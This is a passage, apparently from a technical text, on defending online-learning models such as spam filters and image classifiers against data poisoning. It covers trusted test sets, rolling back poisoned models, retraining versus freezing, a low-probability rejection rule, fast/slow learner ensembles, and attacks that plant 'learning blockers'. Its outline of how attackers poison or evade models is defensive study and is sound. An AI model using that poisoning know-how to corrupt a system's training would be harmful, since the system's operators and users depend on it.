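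Trusted labels would prevent the padded copies from training the two-weight filter to accept the pitch. They wouldn't protect the honest invoice that the filter blocked after a recipient correctly marked one of those copies as spam. A test set that included ordinary invoices could catch that mistake before deployment. The operator should keep the old test messages so that slow changes remain visible. The operator should also add new messages from a trusted source, because a test set based only on last year's mail would give a lower score to a filter that had adapted to newer mail.

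To roll back a poisoned model, the operator has to restore a version saved before the attack began, which may be long before any damage was visible. After the attack by Pang and colleagues, restoring the model from just before the collapse would keep the effects of a thousand poisoned batches. The operator also has to delete the stored poisoned inputs, or the model may learn from them again in the next training run.

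### Retrain or freeze?

Freezing a model stops all poisoning through updates and keeps a certificate against evasion valid. But it also gives an evasion attacker a fixed target, so the attacker can take months to find an input that works and then reuse it indefinitely. Huang and colleagues recommend retraining against such attackers, but warn that careless retraining lets an attacker turn a weak attack into a strong one over many rounds. They give no figures for how quickly a frozen detector goes out of date.

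The experiments by Su and colleagues on degraded photos allow a rough comparison between updating a model and freezing it. Under the strongest attacks, Tent's error rate was 73.9% and that of the more cautious ROID was 19.1%, compared with 43.8% for a frozen network. Freezing was therefore safer than updating with Tent, but less safe than updating with ROID. The severe degradation of the photos favoured adaptation, so ROID's advantage over freezing would probably be smaller where data change slowly.

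Careful updating can keep a model from learning to resist evasion, because the examples that would repair the weakness can look like poison. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, tested a rule that rejects an example if the model gives its label a probability below 10%. An attack raised the rate at which a handwritten-digit classifier confused 6 and 9 from 12% to 25%, and the rule prevented this increase entirely. But if a new kind of spam evades a filter so well that the filter gives it a 5% chance of being spam, the rule rejects the example even when a user has labeled it correctly. The rule also does nothing for a two-class filter that labels mail with its own predictions, since the predicted label always has a probability of at least 50%.

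Attackers can also target a model's ability to learn. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes six attacks that plant "learning blockers" in one round of training to interfere with later rounds. An operator facing such an attack would still take on the risk of updating the model but would not get the full benefit.

Collinge and colleagues also tried to combine the advantages of updating and freezing by running a fast learner alongside a nearly frozen one, whose steps were a thousand times smaller. A clean validation set of 200 examples determined how much weight each received. The fast learner normally had 92% of the weight. Its share fell to 8% during an attack that poisoned 17% of the data, then returned to 92% after it recovered. A patient attacker could still move the slow learner.

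An operator who is unsure how often to retrain could run a frozen copy beside the updating model and compare them each week on trusted examples. If the frozen copy does almost as well after a month, weekly retraining is probably not worth the risk of poisoning. If the updating model suddenly does worse than the frozen copy, the operator has reason to look for poisoned data and can use the frozen copy in the meantime.
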